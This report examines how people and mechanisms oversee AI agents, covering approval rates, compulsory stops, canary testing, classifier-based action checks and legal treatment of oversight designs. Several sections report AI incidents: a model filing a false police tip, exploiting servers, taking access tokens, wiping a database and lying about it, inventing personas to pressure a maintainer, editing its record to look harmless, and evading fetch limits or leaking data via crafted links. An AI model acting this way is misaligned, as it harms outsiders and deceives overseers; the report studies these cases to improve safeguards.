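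Users of coding agents seem to approve fewer actions by choice as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Some of this increase may occur because users who get no approval prompts have to interrupt the agent to object. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical context (32 percent of interruptions).

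## When a compulsory stop prevents harm

A user can interrupt an agent only if she is watching at the right moment. In two recent cases nobody was watching, and nothing else blocked the agent.

### Harm that nobody stopped

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one page had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page described nobody. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but not to fill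 in forms.

Anthropic noticed on September 28, ten weeks later, and told the police in October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip did little damage because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The spam filter, which Anthropic didn't control, stopped the tip as a checkpoint would have.

The tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In another, a Claude model couldn't reach a tool on a university's server, so it exploited a flaw to run its own commands there. In a third, a model took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it should stop. The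 company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair, but it took ten weeks to notice the false murder tip, so it may have missed other cases.

A coding agent made by Replit did more damage in 2025. Its user had told it to make no changes, but it wiped a production database, the kind a live service runs on, and then gave a false account of what it had done. Mitchell and colleagues cite the case as an example of agents silently editing or deleting files.

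In both cases the only barrier was an instruction, which the model had to interpret and could ignore. An enforced checkpoint operates outside the model. If Anthropic's software had blocked form submissions and the coding agent's database account had lacked permission to delete, neither model's decision would have mattered.

Models sometimes stop by themselves, but not reliably. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests they had been told were simulated. Anthropic later edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, then gave the record back to the model, Claude Mythos 5. It still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely.

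The argument for making such stops compulsory is strongest when the harm falls on outsiders. A developer who runs an agent on her own files has reason to be careful, but the Philadelphia police had no say in Anthropic's test and no way to know about it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic admits that before the July incidents it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment, when it needed several.

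Anthropic has since added more safeguards without being legally required to. Software now looks for attempts to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company announced in the October report that it had also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. These stops came after the incidents, which strengthens the case for making them compulsory. But Anthropic's list of forbidden actions suggests that such a law would be hard to write, because the people who ran the test didn't think of forms and a legislator probably wouldn't have either.

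### A maintainer who said no

The best-documented stop of 2026 involved an agent that was trying to deceive the person who stopped it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a security exercise in which agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs.

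In the most serious run, the agent proposed a harmful change to an open-source project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public had become suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer, and that the agent then tried to discredit the student from a second account.

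The maintainer's approval was an enforced checkpoint. The agent could propose the change and argue for it, but it couldn't add the code itself. No statute required this checkpoint. Open-source projects use it because strangers send them code of very uneven quality.

AISI's own monitoring also worked, but more slowly. The unsanctioned actions began on July 25, and on July 28 security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system. They ended every run within an hour of the alert. If the maintainer had accepted the change at once, the code might have reached users before anyone at AISI knew about it.

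AISI does not treat the refusal as proof that human review is enough. It warns that several of the attempts came close to succeeding, and that "human vigilance" stopped them, not a technical safeguard that would dependably stop a stronger agent. It now plans monitoring that can block an action as it happens. A single refusal also doesn't show how often reviewers would catch such attempts, because nobody knows how many other maintainers would have accepted the code. The conditions were also unusual, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that fault.

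### Why this review worked

The maintainer stopped a harmful proposal, while 86 percent of Anthropic's paid testers approved one. The maintainer may simply have been more careful, but the circumstances were also better in ways that experiments and accident reports suggest matter.

One is workload. A maintainer judges whole proposals, whereas the testers faced a stream of commands and caught fewer dangerous ones late in a session. Turan's model of a tiring reviewer gives a reason to expect the same elsewhere, though its numbers are assumed. Anthropic, which trains its models on large numbers of practice tasks, has also had trouble with a long queue. When automated monitors flag a task as faulty, a person decides what to do about it, and by spring 2026 faults were arriving faster than staff could deal with them. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms,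 which left flawed tasks in use. The company doesn't say that overwork caused these mistakes, but the backlog may well have contributed.

If people can review only a few actions well, those should mostly be the ones that nobody can undo. A retailer that samples last week's refunds loses some money on the bad ones but can adjust its rules. A check a week later would help little with a deleted database that had no backup, or with harmful code that thousands of people have already installed. Singapore's government framework for agents lists irreversible actions among those that should wait for a person to review them, along with high-stakes actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has marked. People also seem more willing to object to larger decisions, judging by the 39 percent of whole plans that Claude Code's users reject.

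The maintainer also had evidence that didn't come from the agent, whose own account couldn't be trusted. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The Replit agent had also lied about the database. Neely (2026) argues in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* that approvers need context independent of the agent's description of what it wants to do. This is a consultant's opinion, but Hossain and colleagues' experiment supports it. Their volunteers stopped far more unsafe requests when they could see the user's instruction and the relevant history.

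Reading that evidence takes time. Hossain's better-informed volunteers typically took about twice as long over each decision, so a company that held them to the old pace would have wasted the extra information. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 had about a minute to decide, and waiting would probably have corrected the error. The maintainer, by contrast, had no deadline, and the agent's invented supporters could apply pressure but not impose one.

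They couldn't overrule the maintainer either. Staff who are formally allowed to refuse also need to know when to do so. Knight Capital's technicians kept looking for a fault while the router lost millions of dollars a minute, because nobody had told them when to disconnect it. An employee who can reject requests also has a reason not to if her bonus depends on the number of cases she clears. Mitchell and colleagues would drop such targets and reward careful review.

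They also recommend that an agent's overseer should not benefit when its output is approved. A developer who uses a coding agent routinely breaks this rule, since she oversees the agent and also wants the job finished. Most of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment would have earned more by following the AI, and they did little to correct its bias. European trading rules handle the problem better because they require a blocked order to go to the risk management department as well as to be approved by a designated person. Still, nobody seems to have run an experiment in which only the reviewer's stake in approval varies, so this condition has weaker support than the ones on workload and evidence.

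### Keeping reviewers in practice

Companies that build agent platforms have begun to limit which actions need approval. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent released in 2025, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. It required the user to watch it work on sensitive sites such as email, and it declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask the user a yes-or-no question or return control to let the user change the details. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers choose which of an agent's tools a person must approve, edit or reject the use of.

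A manager who can only approve or refuse a $1,000 refund must either overpay or reject a valid claim if the customer spent $100. The option to edit lets her reduce the refund to the correct amount.

Rationing leaves a reviewer who sees 15 unusual refunds a day less tired than one who sees 300, but it also gives her less practice at recognising an ordinary one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when she has to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

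Their remedies include having overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, so that the manager would decide some refunds from scratch. They also suggest that employers enforce breaks, rotate people between assisted and unassisted work, and split oversight of long tasks into shifts. Another proposal is for the reviewer to record her own view before seeing the agent's. That might have helped the mammography readers who overlooked cancers when the AI had marked nothing, but it would use up much of the time an agent saves.

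The paper also warns of a feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train the next version on it. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour agents that produce confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careless approval even more likely. The same problem affects the popular proposal to relax approvals once an agent has proved reliable, since an agent's record may look clean because reviewers missed its mistakes.

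One objection is that the loss of skill is modest and temporary, and that people will learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they unfold. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt. Much of the evidence on skills in their position paper comes from self-reports and from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. They haven't tested whether their remedies raise the catch rate.

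### How to test a checkpoint

A company can measure the catch rate by slipping known bad cases into the queue and counting how many the reviewer stops. Mitchell and colleagues call these cases canaries. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers used the same method, with one planted command per session.

The approval rate is no substitute. In an invented example, two of the retailer's managers each review 300 refund requests a day for 20 days, and 1 percent of the requests are bad. As in the earlier example, 95 percent of the bad requests are for $40 and the rest are for $1,000. The retailer also plants 50 bad requests in each manager's queue, and its payment system cancels any planted request that a manager approves.

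| | Manager A | Manager B |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Bad requests among them | 60 | 60 |
| Bad requests rejected | 48 | 12 |
| Good requests rejected | 0 | 36 |
| Approval rate for real requests | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Planted requests caught | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Expected loss from bad refunds | $1,056 | $4,224 |

Both managers rejected 48 real requests, so their approval rates are identical. But B let through four times as many bad refunds and turned away 36 honest customers. The retailer can't see this from its records because it doesn't know which real requests were bad, but it can see that A caught 80 percent of the planted requests and B only 20 percent.

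By comparison, a $500 limit would have stopped the three $1,000 refunds but let through the 57 small ones, which cost $2,280 in total. Manager A saves $1,224 more than the limit would, while B does worse than the limit. A retailer with only B would therefore be safer with the limit. One with A would be safer keeping her, though her salary might outweigh the extra saving.

Fifty planted cases are enough to compare A and B but not to measure either one's catch rate precisely. By a standard statistical formula, A's true catch rate probably lies between 67 and 89 percent and B's between 11 and 33 percent. If the retailer had planted only five cases and A had caught four, her true rate could be from about 38 to 96 percent.

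The test can also overstate the reviewer's performance. The planted cases nearly double the share of bad requests in her queue, from 1 to 1.8 percent, and people tend to look harder when they see bad requests more often. Planted cases may also be cruder than real fraud. Like tests of automatic checks, they cover only the errors that somebody has thought of. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's new tooling blocked every case in the October report when the company tried it on them. That is reassuring about those cases, but Anthropic already knew about them when it built the tooling.

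The retailer should also count rejected good requests, or a manager could score 100 percent by refusing everyone. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed canary to trigger a break, a change of task or more training. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes, and that a measure becomes less useful once people work towards it. A manager who fears for her job may learn to recognise the canaries and rush through the other requests.

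### Stops that nobody can waive

If a reviewer can approve an action, an agent or a fraudster can keep pressing her until she does. Some checkpoints prevent this by always denying the action, whatever the user or the agent wants during the session. At Citigroup, the trader clicked past the soft warnings but could not override the hard blocks.

One common rule of this kind prevents an agent from sending secrets to an outsider. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* explains that a web address can carry information as well as a destination, and that websites often log the addresses visitors request. An attacker could therefore use a malicious page to get an agent to add the user's private details to a link and open it. The user might see nothing odd, and the attacker would only have to read the log to get the details.

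Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2025), stopped Claude from constructing web addresses with its page-fetching tool. Claude can open only addresses that the user has supplied or that an earlier search or page has returned. The rule doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack, so it protects a tired, hurried or completely fooled user as well as an alert one.

The rule still has to cover every route. Willison (2026) reports that a researcher, Ayush Paul, found a gap in this design and got Claude to leak private information. The October report also describes Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits on its fetching tool. An agent that works around restrictions will look for gaps in a fixed rule just as it looks for a reviewer it can persuade. But once the rule's designers find a gap, they can close it for every user at once, whereas persuading one reviewer to be more careful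 doesn't make the next one more careful.

Fixed rules also block legitimate actions. A programmer may need to send a password to a new company server that the rule doesn't recognise. If she can't waive the rule, she has to ask an administrator to change it and wait. This delay is part of the protection, since the administrator isn't in the middle of the task and the agent can't argue with him. But if it happens every day, she will probably start working outside the system. Rules that always deny therefore suit actions that are dangerous and seldom legitimate, such as sending passwords to unknown websites. They suit refunds less well, because many large claims are legitimate.

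### Which stop counts as a human decision?

If a law requires a person to decide each case, only a stop the person can waive will provide that decision. When a fixed rule blocks an agent from sending out a password, nobody has considered that particular password. An outsider can find out who wrote the rule and when, but this is general rather than specific authorisation.

Whether a person or software decides often doesn't matter when the decision is not to act. The EU's rule on face matching requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but not for a decision not to act. Software that discards blurred images before review would comply, and would give the reviewers more time for the other images.

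Article 22 of the GDPR does matter when a refusal itself harms someone. Suppose the retailer's credit agent automatically rejects anyone whose debts exceed half their income. This limit might prevent more bad loans than a clerk who approves whatever the agent recommends. But Article 22 would apply to the automatic refusal, so the retailer would need one of the article's exceptions. Letting the clerk waive the limit could take the decision outside the article if he actually used his judgement, but it would also let him approve the loans that the limit was meant to stop.

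For most agents, the builder can use both a fixed rule and a human reviewer by applying the rule first. The rule blocks actions that nobody should approve, including errors the reviewer would miss, and she decides on the rest. Her signature satisfies the legal demand for a human decision. The law would make the agent less safe if the builder could afford only one of the two and chose the reviewer because an inspector would ask to see her signature.

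## Designs that keep someone answerable without approving every action

Dropping the reviewer's signature makes sense only if another design protects people better and still leaves someone to answer for the agent's mistakes. Builders have at least four options, which they can combine: setting limits in advance, checking each action automatically, reviewing a sample of actions afterwards, or relying on the organisation's liability instead of an individual approver's.

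### Limits with a name and an expiry date

Suppose the retailer's head of refunds signs a permission that lets the refund agent pay up to $500 per order and $5,000 a day, only to the card that paid for the order, until the end of the quarter. The payment software, which the agent can't change, rejects any refund that breaks these terms. Larger claims go to an employee. When the permission expires, the agent stops paying refunds until the head of refunds renews it.

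The signed permission shows who allowed refunds of a given size. The daily cap stops the agent from paying out more than $5,000 a day, however badly it misbehaves, whereas a manager who clicks through refunds one by one has no cap. The expiry date makes someone review the limits, which nobody did at Citigroup after staff loosened a control in March 2020.

The law has long tied responsibility to the amount of authority someone hands over. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the example of Roman law, which held masters liable for business deals that enslaved people made for them. A master who had ordered the deal was fully liable, but one who had only provided a fund to manage was liable up to the fund's value.

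Numerical limits can't take account of a customer's circumstances. If she missed the return deadline because she was in hospital, the software treats her return like any other late one. Permission in advance works best where a rule can settle most cases and a person handles the exceptions.

### A second model that checks each action

The best-documented example of the second design is Claude Code's automatic check, which was far better than the paid testers at stopping dangerous commands. The agent can read and search files without being checked, and it can also edit files inside the project folder because the user can review those changes later. A second AI model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, checks most other actions, such as running commands, fetching web pages or starting further agents.

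The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic tried leaving this material in, the classifier got worse at catching overreach. But without this material, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

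The classifier first outputs only yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons about the same material in a second pass before deciding. More than twenty default rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company, weakening security and skipping required checks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to judge what the script does, which a human who sees only the script's name can't do.

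The classifier also considers what the user authorised. If she asks the agent to "clean up old branches", it isn't allowed to delete the copies on a shared server, because she might have meant only those on her own computer. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is available, it ends the run.

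Anthropic measured both passes on three sets of actions:

| What Anthropic tested | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 from its own staff's work | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overreach missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass therefore avoids about 810 false alarms in 10,000 harmless actions, but it also makes the classifier miss more than twice as much overreach. A company that cared more about safety than speed could send everything the first pass flags to a person, if it had people with time to review it. The 17 percent figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent.

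Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the check. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic warns against treating that as the miss rate in ordinary use.

### Would the checker make the same mistakes?

The classifier is a Claude model judging a Claude agent, so both may miss the same problems. Hiding the agent's explanations keeps them from swaying the classifier, but doesn't remove errors that both models learned in training.

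Anthropic's results give some reason to worry that the classifier and the agent share a blind spot. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The agent presumably misread the instruction in the same way. But people misread vague instructions too, so this doesn't prove that the blind spot is shared. Running the same cases through another company's checker would be a better test.

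A human reviewer may also miss the dangerous commands that the check misses, since Anthropic's testers caught few of them. Fixed limits, such as a payment system rejecting refunds above $500, are more independent because they don't depend on interpreting anyone's instructions.

Claude Code's handover to the user is also weaker than it sounds. A user who takes over after three blocks sees where the agent kept running into the rules, but not a dangerous action that the classifier confidently allowed. She also has to approve actions one at a time, which the testers did badly, though the blocks might make her more careful. A retailer could instead refer each refund its checker was unsure about to an employee, along with the reason.

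Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. It also blocks some actions, such as sending secrets to outsiders, unless the user leaves automatic mode and approves them or runs the command herself.

The check doesn't settle who is answerable when it misses something. It might be the user who gave a vague instruction, the administrator who chose the mode, or Anthropic. A company that uses such a check would need to decide this beforehand and record it.

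### Utah's prescribing pilot

On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The one-year pilot covers only topical treatments such as creams, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

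The stages differ in how likely they are to reveal a fault. Suppose one prescription in 200 is wrong and the physician always recognises a wrong one. The chance of her finding at least one error is 39 percent over the first 100 patients and 92 percent over the first 500. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is 39 percent even after 500 patients. A clean record over the first 100 patients is therefore weak evidence that rare errors are absent, and the physician may also miss some errors because she has already seen the AI's recommendation.

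Sampling protects any one patient even less. An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI system from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. A physician verifies the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the pilot samples about 10 percent at random, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore. If the system renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and five were wrong, a 10 percent sample would miss all five in about 59 percent of months. When the sample did include one, the patient might already have taken the drug.

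That is easier to accept for an acne cream than for a heart drug, because most patients can stop using the cream. Sampling also helps later patients if the company fixes the fault. Sampling can't replace limits on what the system may prescribe, and Utah doesn't use it that way.

Both pilots needed special permission. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust an existing rule for one AI product for a limited, supervised period, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Dinsmore's main legal concern about the Doctronic pilot is that the system does work the law reserves for licensed professionals. This is one of the clearest cases of a law disfavouring a design with fewer human approvals.

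Nobody has shown that staged review is safer than having a doctor approve every prescription, so Utah's Doctronic pilot isn't yet a case of the law making patients less safe. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's medical licensing board urged the state in April to suspend the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Hooper Lundy notes that the reported incidents ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", which is somewhat reassuring, but after the first stage the state hears mainly about errors that somebody noticed.

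### When the organisation has to pay

Under the fourth design, a harmed customer makes a claim against the retailer and doesn't have to identify the employee at fault. The retailer can't avoid liability by blaming a clerk who clicked "approve", so it gains nothing from employing one who never catches a mistake. It can instead spend the money on whichever safeguard works best. Regulators took a similar approach when they fined Citigroup for its trader's error.

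The danger is that nobody in the organisation ends up responsible. Suppose one employee knows that the agent refuses too many new customers, and another knows that someone has switched off the alert for complaints, but neither knows both facts. Mukherjee and Chang explain that American courts have sometimes combined employees' knowledge in such cases, treating the company as knowing everything its staff knew between them.

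That helps a court blame the company, but it gives neither employee a reason to turn the alert back on. The company may also treat damages as a cost of doing business. Britain's Senior Managers Regime partly addresses this by giving the named manager a personal reason to connect the two facts.

### Tracing fault through the machine

If several companies had a hand in the agent, a court also has to divide the blame among them. Mukherjee and Chang propose a method they call *Operational Agency*. The agent itself bears no liability. Instead, the court examines how it works for evidence about the people behind it:

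- The goals its makers gave it serve as evidence of what they intended.
- The risks it could predict serve as evidence of what they should have foreseen.
- Its safeguards serve as evidence of how careful they were.

The court then draws a graph linking the people, companies and AI agents involved, and gives each link a weight, such as heavy, moderate or light, according to how much it contributed to the harm.

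In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks an imaginary agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it launches other agents that copy protected material. The developer had rewarded CreatorBot for gathering data quickly, ignored its logged warnings about copyright, and relied on a block list that was easy to get around. The developer's link is therefore heavy and the user's is light. If the user had told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions, her link would be heavy too.

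The method would suit the refund agent. Suppose the agent pays a fraudster $400 after logging an 80 percent chance of fraud. The vendor had rewarded it for closing cases quickly, the retailer had switched off the fraud alert to save time, and a clerk had told it to process the day's queue. The method would give heavy weight to the vendor's and retailer's links and little to the clerk's, even though she was the last person to use the system.

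Mukherjee and Chang also apply their method to a real crash. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her too, misclassified the collision and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Because no one was at the wheel, the method traces responsibility to the company's design choices. In the Uber case, by contrast, prosecutors charged the operator and not the company.

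The proposal has several weaknesses. It has no formula for weighting links, so two courts could weight the same link differently. No one is at fault under it if a reasonable developer couldn't have foreseen the harm and the safeguards were sound, so some victims would get nothing. It also depends on logs that can incriminate whoever keeps them, which gives developers a reason to record less. Mukherjee and Chang want legislatures to require good records for high-risk systems, and the method probably wouldn't work without such a law.

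It could even bring back the approval step. One fact that counts against CreatorBot's developer is that the agent could launch other agents without asking the user to approve each action. A nervous developer might add a prompt that users click through. To avoid this, a court would have to ask whether such a prompt would have prevented the harm.

### Should the institution have to justify the machine first?

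Courts act only after someone has suffered harm, but Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, wants public bodies to show that using an algorithm is justified before they use it. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

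Green finds that most evidence suggests people can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. Green also finds that a human overseer makes a bad algorithm look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. For example, after Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false face match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

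Under Green's proposal, an agency would first explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. The more a decision depends on individual circumstances, and the less trustworthy the algorithm, the smaller its role should be. If the agency planned to rely on human overseers, it would have to show that they improve the results, first in experiments with laypeople and then with the staff who would do the job, and keep monitoring them. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Green bases this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

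This would supply the evidence that most oversight laws lack, and it would make the people who chose the system answerable. The first flaw Green describes is somewhat overstated, however, since human review seems to have helped in Michigan's benefit-fraud cases. The written case could also become a formality, just as clicking to approve can. An agency whose supplier updates its model every few weeks would need some way to decide which updates require a new vote.

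Lobel (2024) argues in *Automation Rights* that lawmakers hold machines to a higher standard than people, and that the law should sometimes require automation and even forbid human intervention. She proposes comparing people and machines on performance, access, explainability, how easily their failures can be traced, capacity to improve, and liability.

Green's scheme illustrates Lobel's point. When the algorithm is untrustworthy or the decision needs a lot of discretion, Green leaves it to people by default, without first asking for evidence that they decide well. Anthropic's tests provide the kind of comparison Lobel wants for dangerous coding commands, and the machine did much better than people.

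Her own examples are less convincing. She cites a figure that human error causes 94 percent of serious road crashes, but it doesn't measure how many crashes a computer would cause instead. She also notes that airliners may fly as little as 1,000 feet apart vertically if they use autopilot, and calls this a "humans-out-of-the-loop" rule. But the pilots remain in the cockpit and can take over, so in this report's terms they are on the loop.

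The two disagree most sharply about software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Lobel says the evidence shows that it reduces racial bias overall. Green cites studies in which racial disparities grew after courts adopted such tools, because judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Both could be right if the software is less biased than the judges who override it. Lobel could conclude that judges should have less say, while Green doubts that the software belongs in court at all. Comparing error rates can't settle this disagreement, because the answer partly depends on what people think a defendant deserves.

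### People who want a human to decide

Even a very accurate machine may leave someone feeling unheard. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. An essay in Noema magazine argues for "a right to freedom from automation", though it accepts that automation can improve services such as driver's licence renewals. Green, citing Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), grants that a general right may be unwise, but thinks individual justice requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics and context.

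As a compromise, many laws let a machine decide but give the person affected a right to ask for human review afterwards. Twelve of the laws in Green's survey include this right. Green objects that it puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or money to use it.

The retailer could instead let the agent approve claims within its limits but leave every refusal to an employee. Few customers would object to an automated approval. If the agent recommended refusing 30 of 300 claims, the employee would have 16 minutes for each in an eight-hour day, enough to form her own view before seeing the agent's assessment. The limits would still have to contain the losses from bad claims that the agent approved.

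### How the law treats each design

The table below shows whether each design, on its own, would satisfy the law's demand for human involvement. A design marked "Refused" may still be legal to use. For example, a company may use any of these designs to make pictures, but none would make anyone their author.

Refusing some of these designs also makes people safer. For example, trading rules don't let firms rely on checking a sample of trades afterwards, because a faulty program can lose millions of dollars in minutes. Most of the EU rules don't apply yet, and they could still exclude safer designs, depending on how regulators interpret them.

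| Design | US copyright | US weapons policy | Financial regulation | EU AI Act and data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | **Refused:** instructions alone don't make someone an author | **Accepted:** commanders can limit time, area and targets, usually after a senior review of the weapon | **Accepted** for trading, which requires hard limits; EU payment law usually requires consent to the exact amount and payee | **Uncertain:** the AI Act doesn't generally require approval of each action, but Article 22 of the GDPR may restrict significant decisions |
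| Automatic check that refers some cases to a person | **Refused:** checking a work adds no human expression | **Uncertain:** the Pentagon hasn't defined "appropriate" human judgment | **Accepted** for trading, where designated staff can release some blocked orders | **Uncertain:** a draft standard includes intervention after an alert, but face matches generally need two people |
| Review of a sample afterwards | **Refused:** inspecting a finished work doesn't make anyone its author | **Refused:** commanders and operators must be able to exercise judgment over the use of force itself | **Refused** for trading, which requires controls that act before an order reaches the market | **Uncertain:** the draft standard includes later review, but it may come too late to prevent harm |
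| Liability on the organisation | **Refused:** answering for a work isn't the same as creating it | **Refused:** commanders remain personally accountable | **Refused:** firms pay the fines, but they also need automatic limits and, in Britain, named senior managers | **Refused:** paying for harm doesn't replace the duty to provide oversight |
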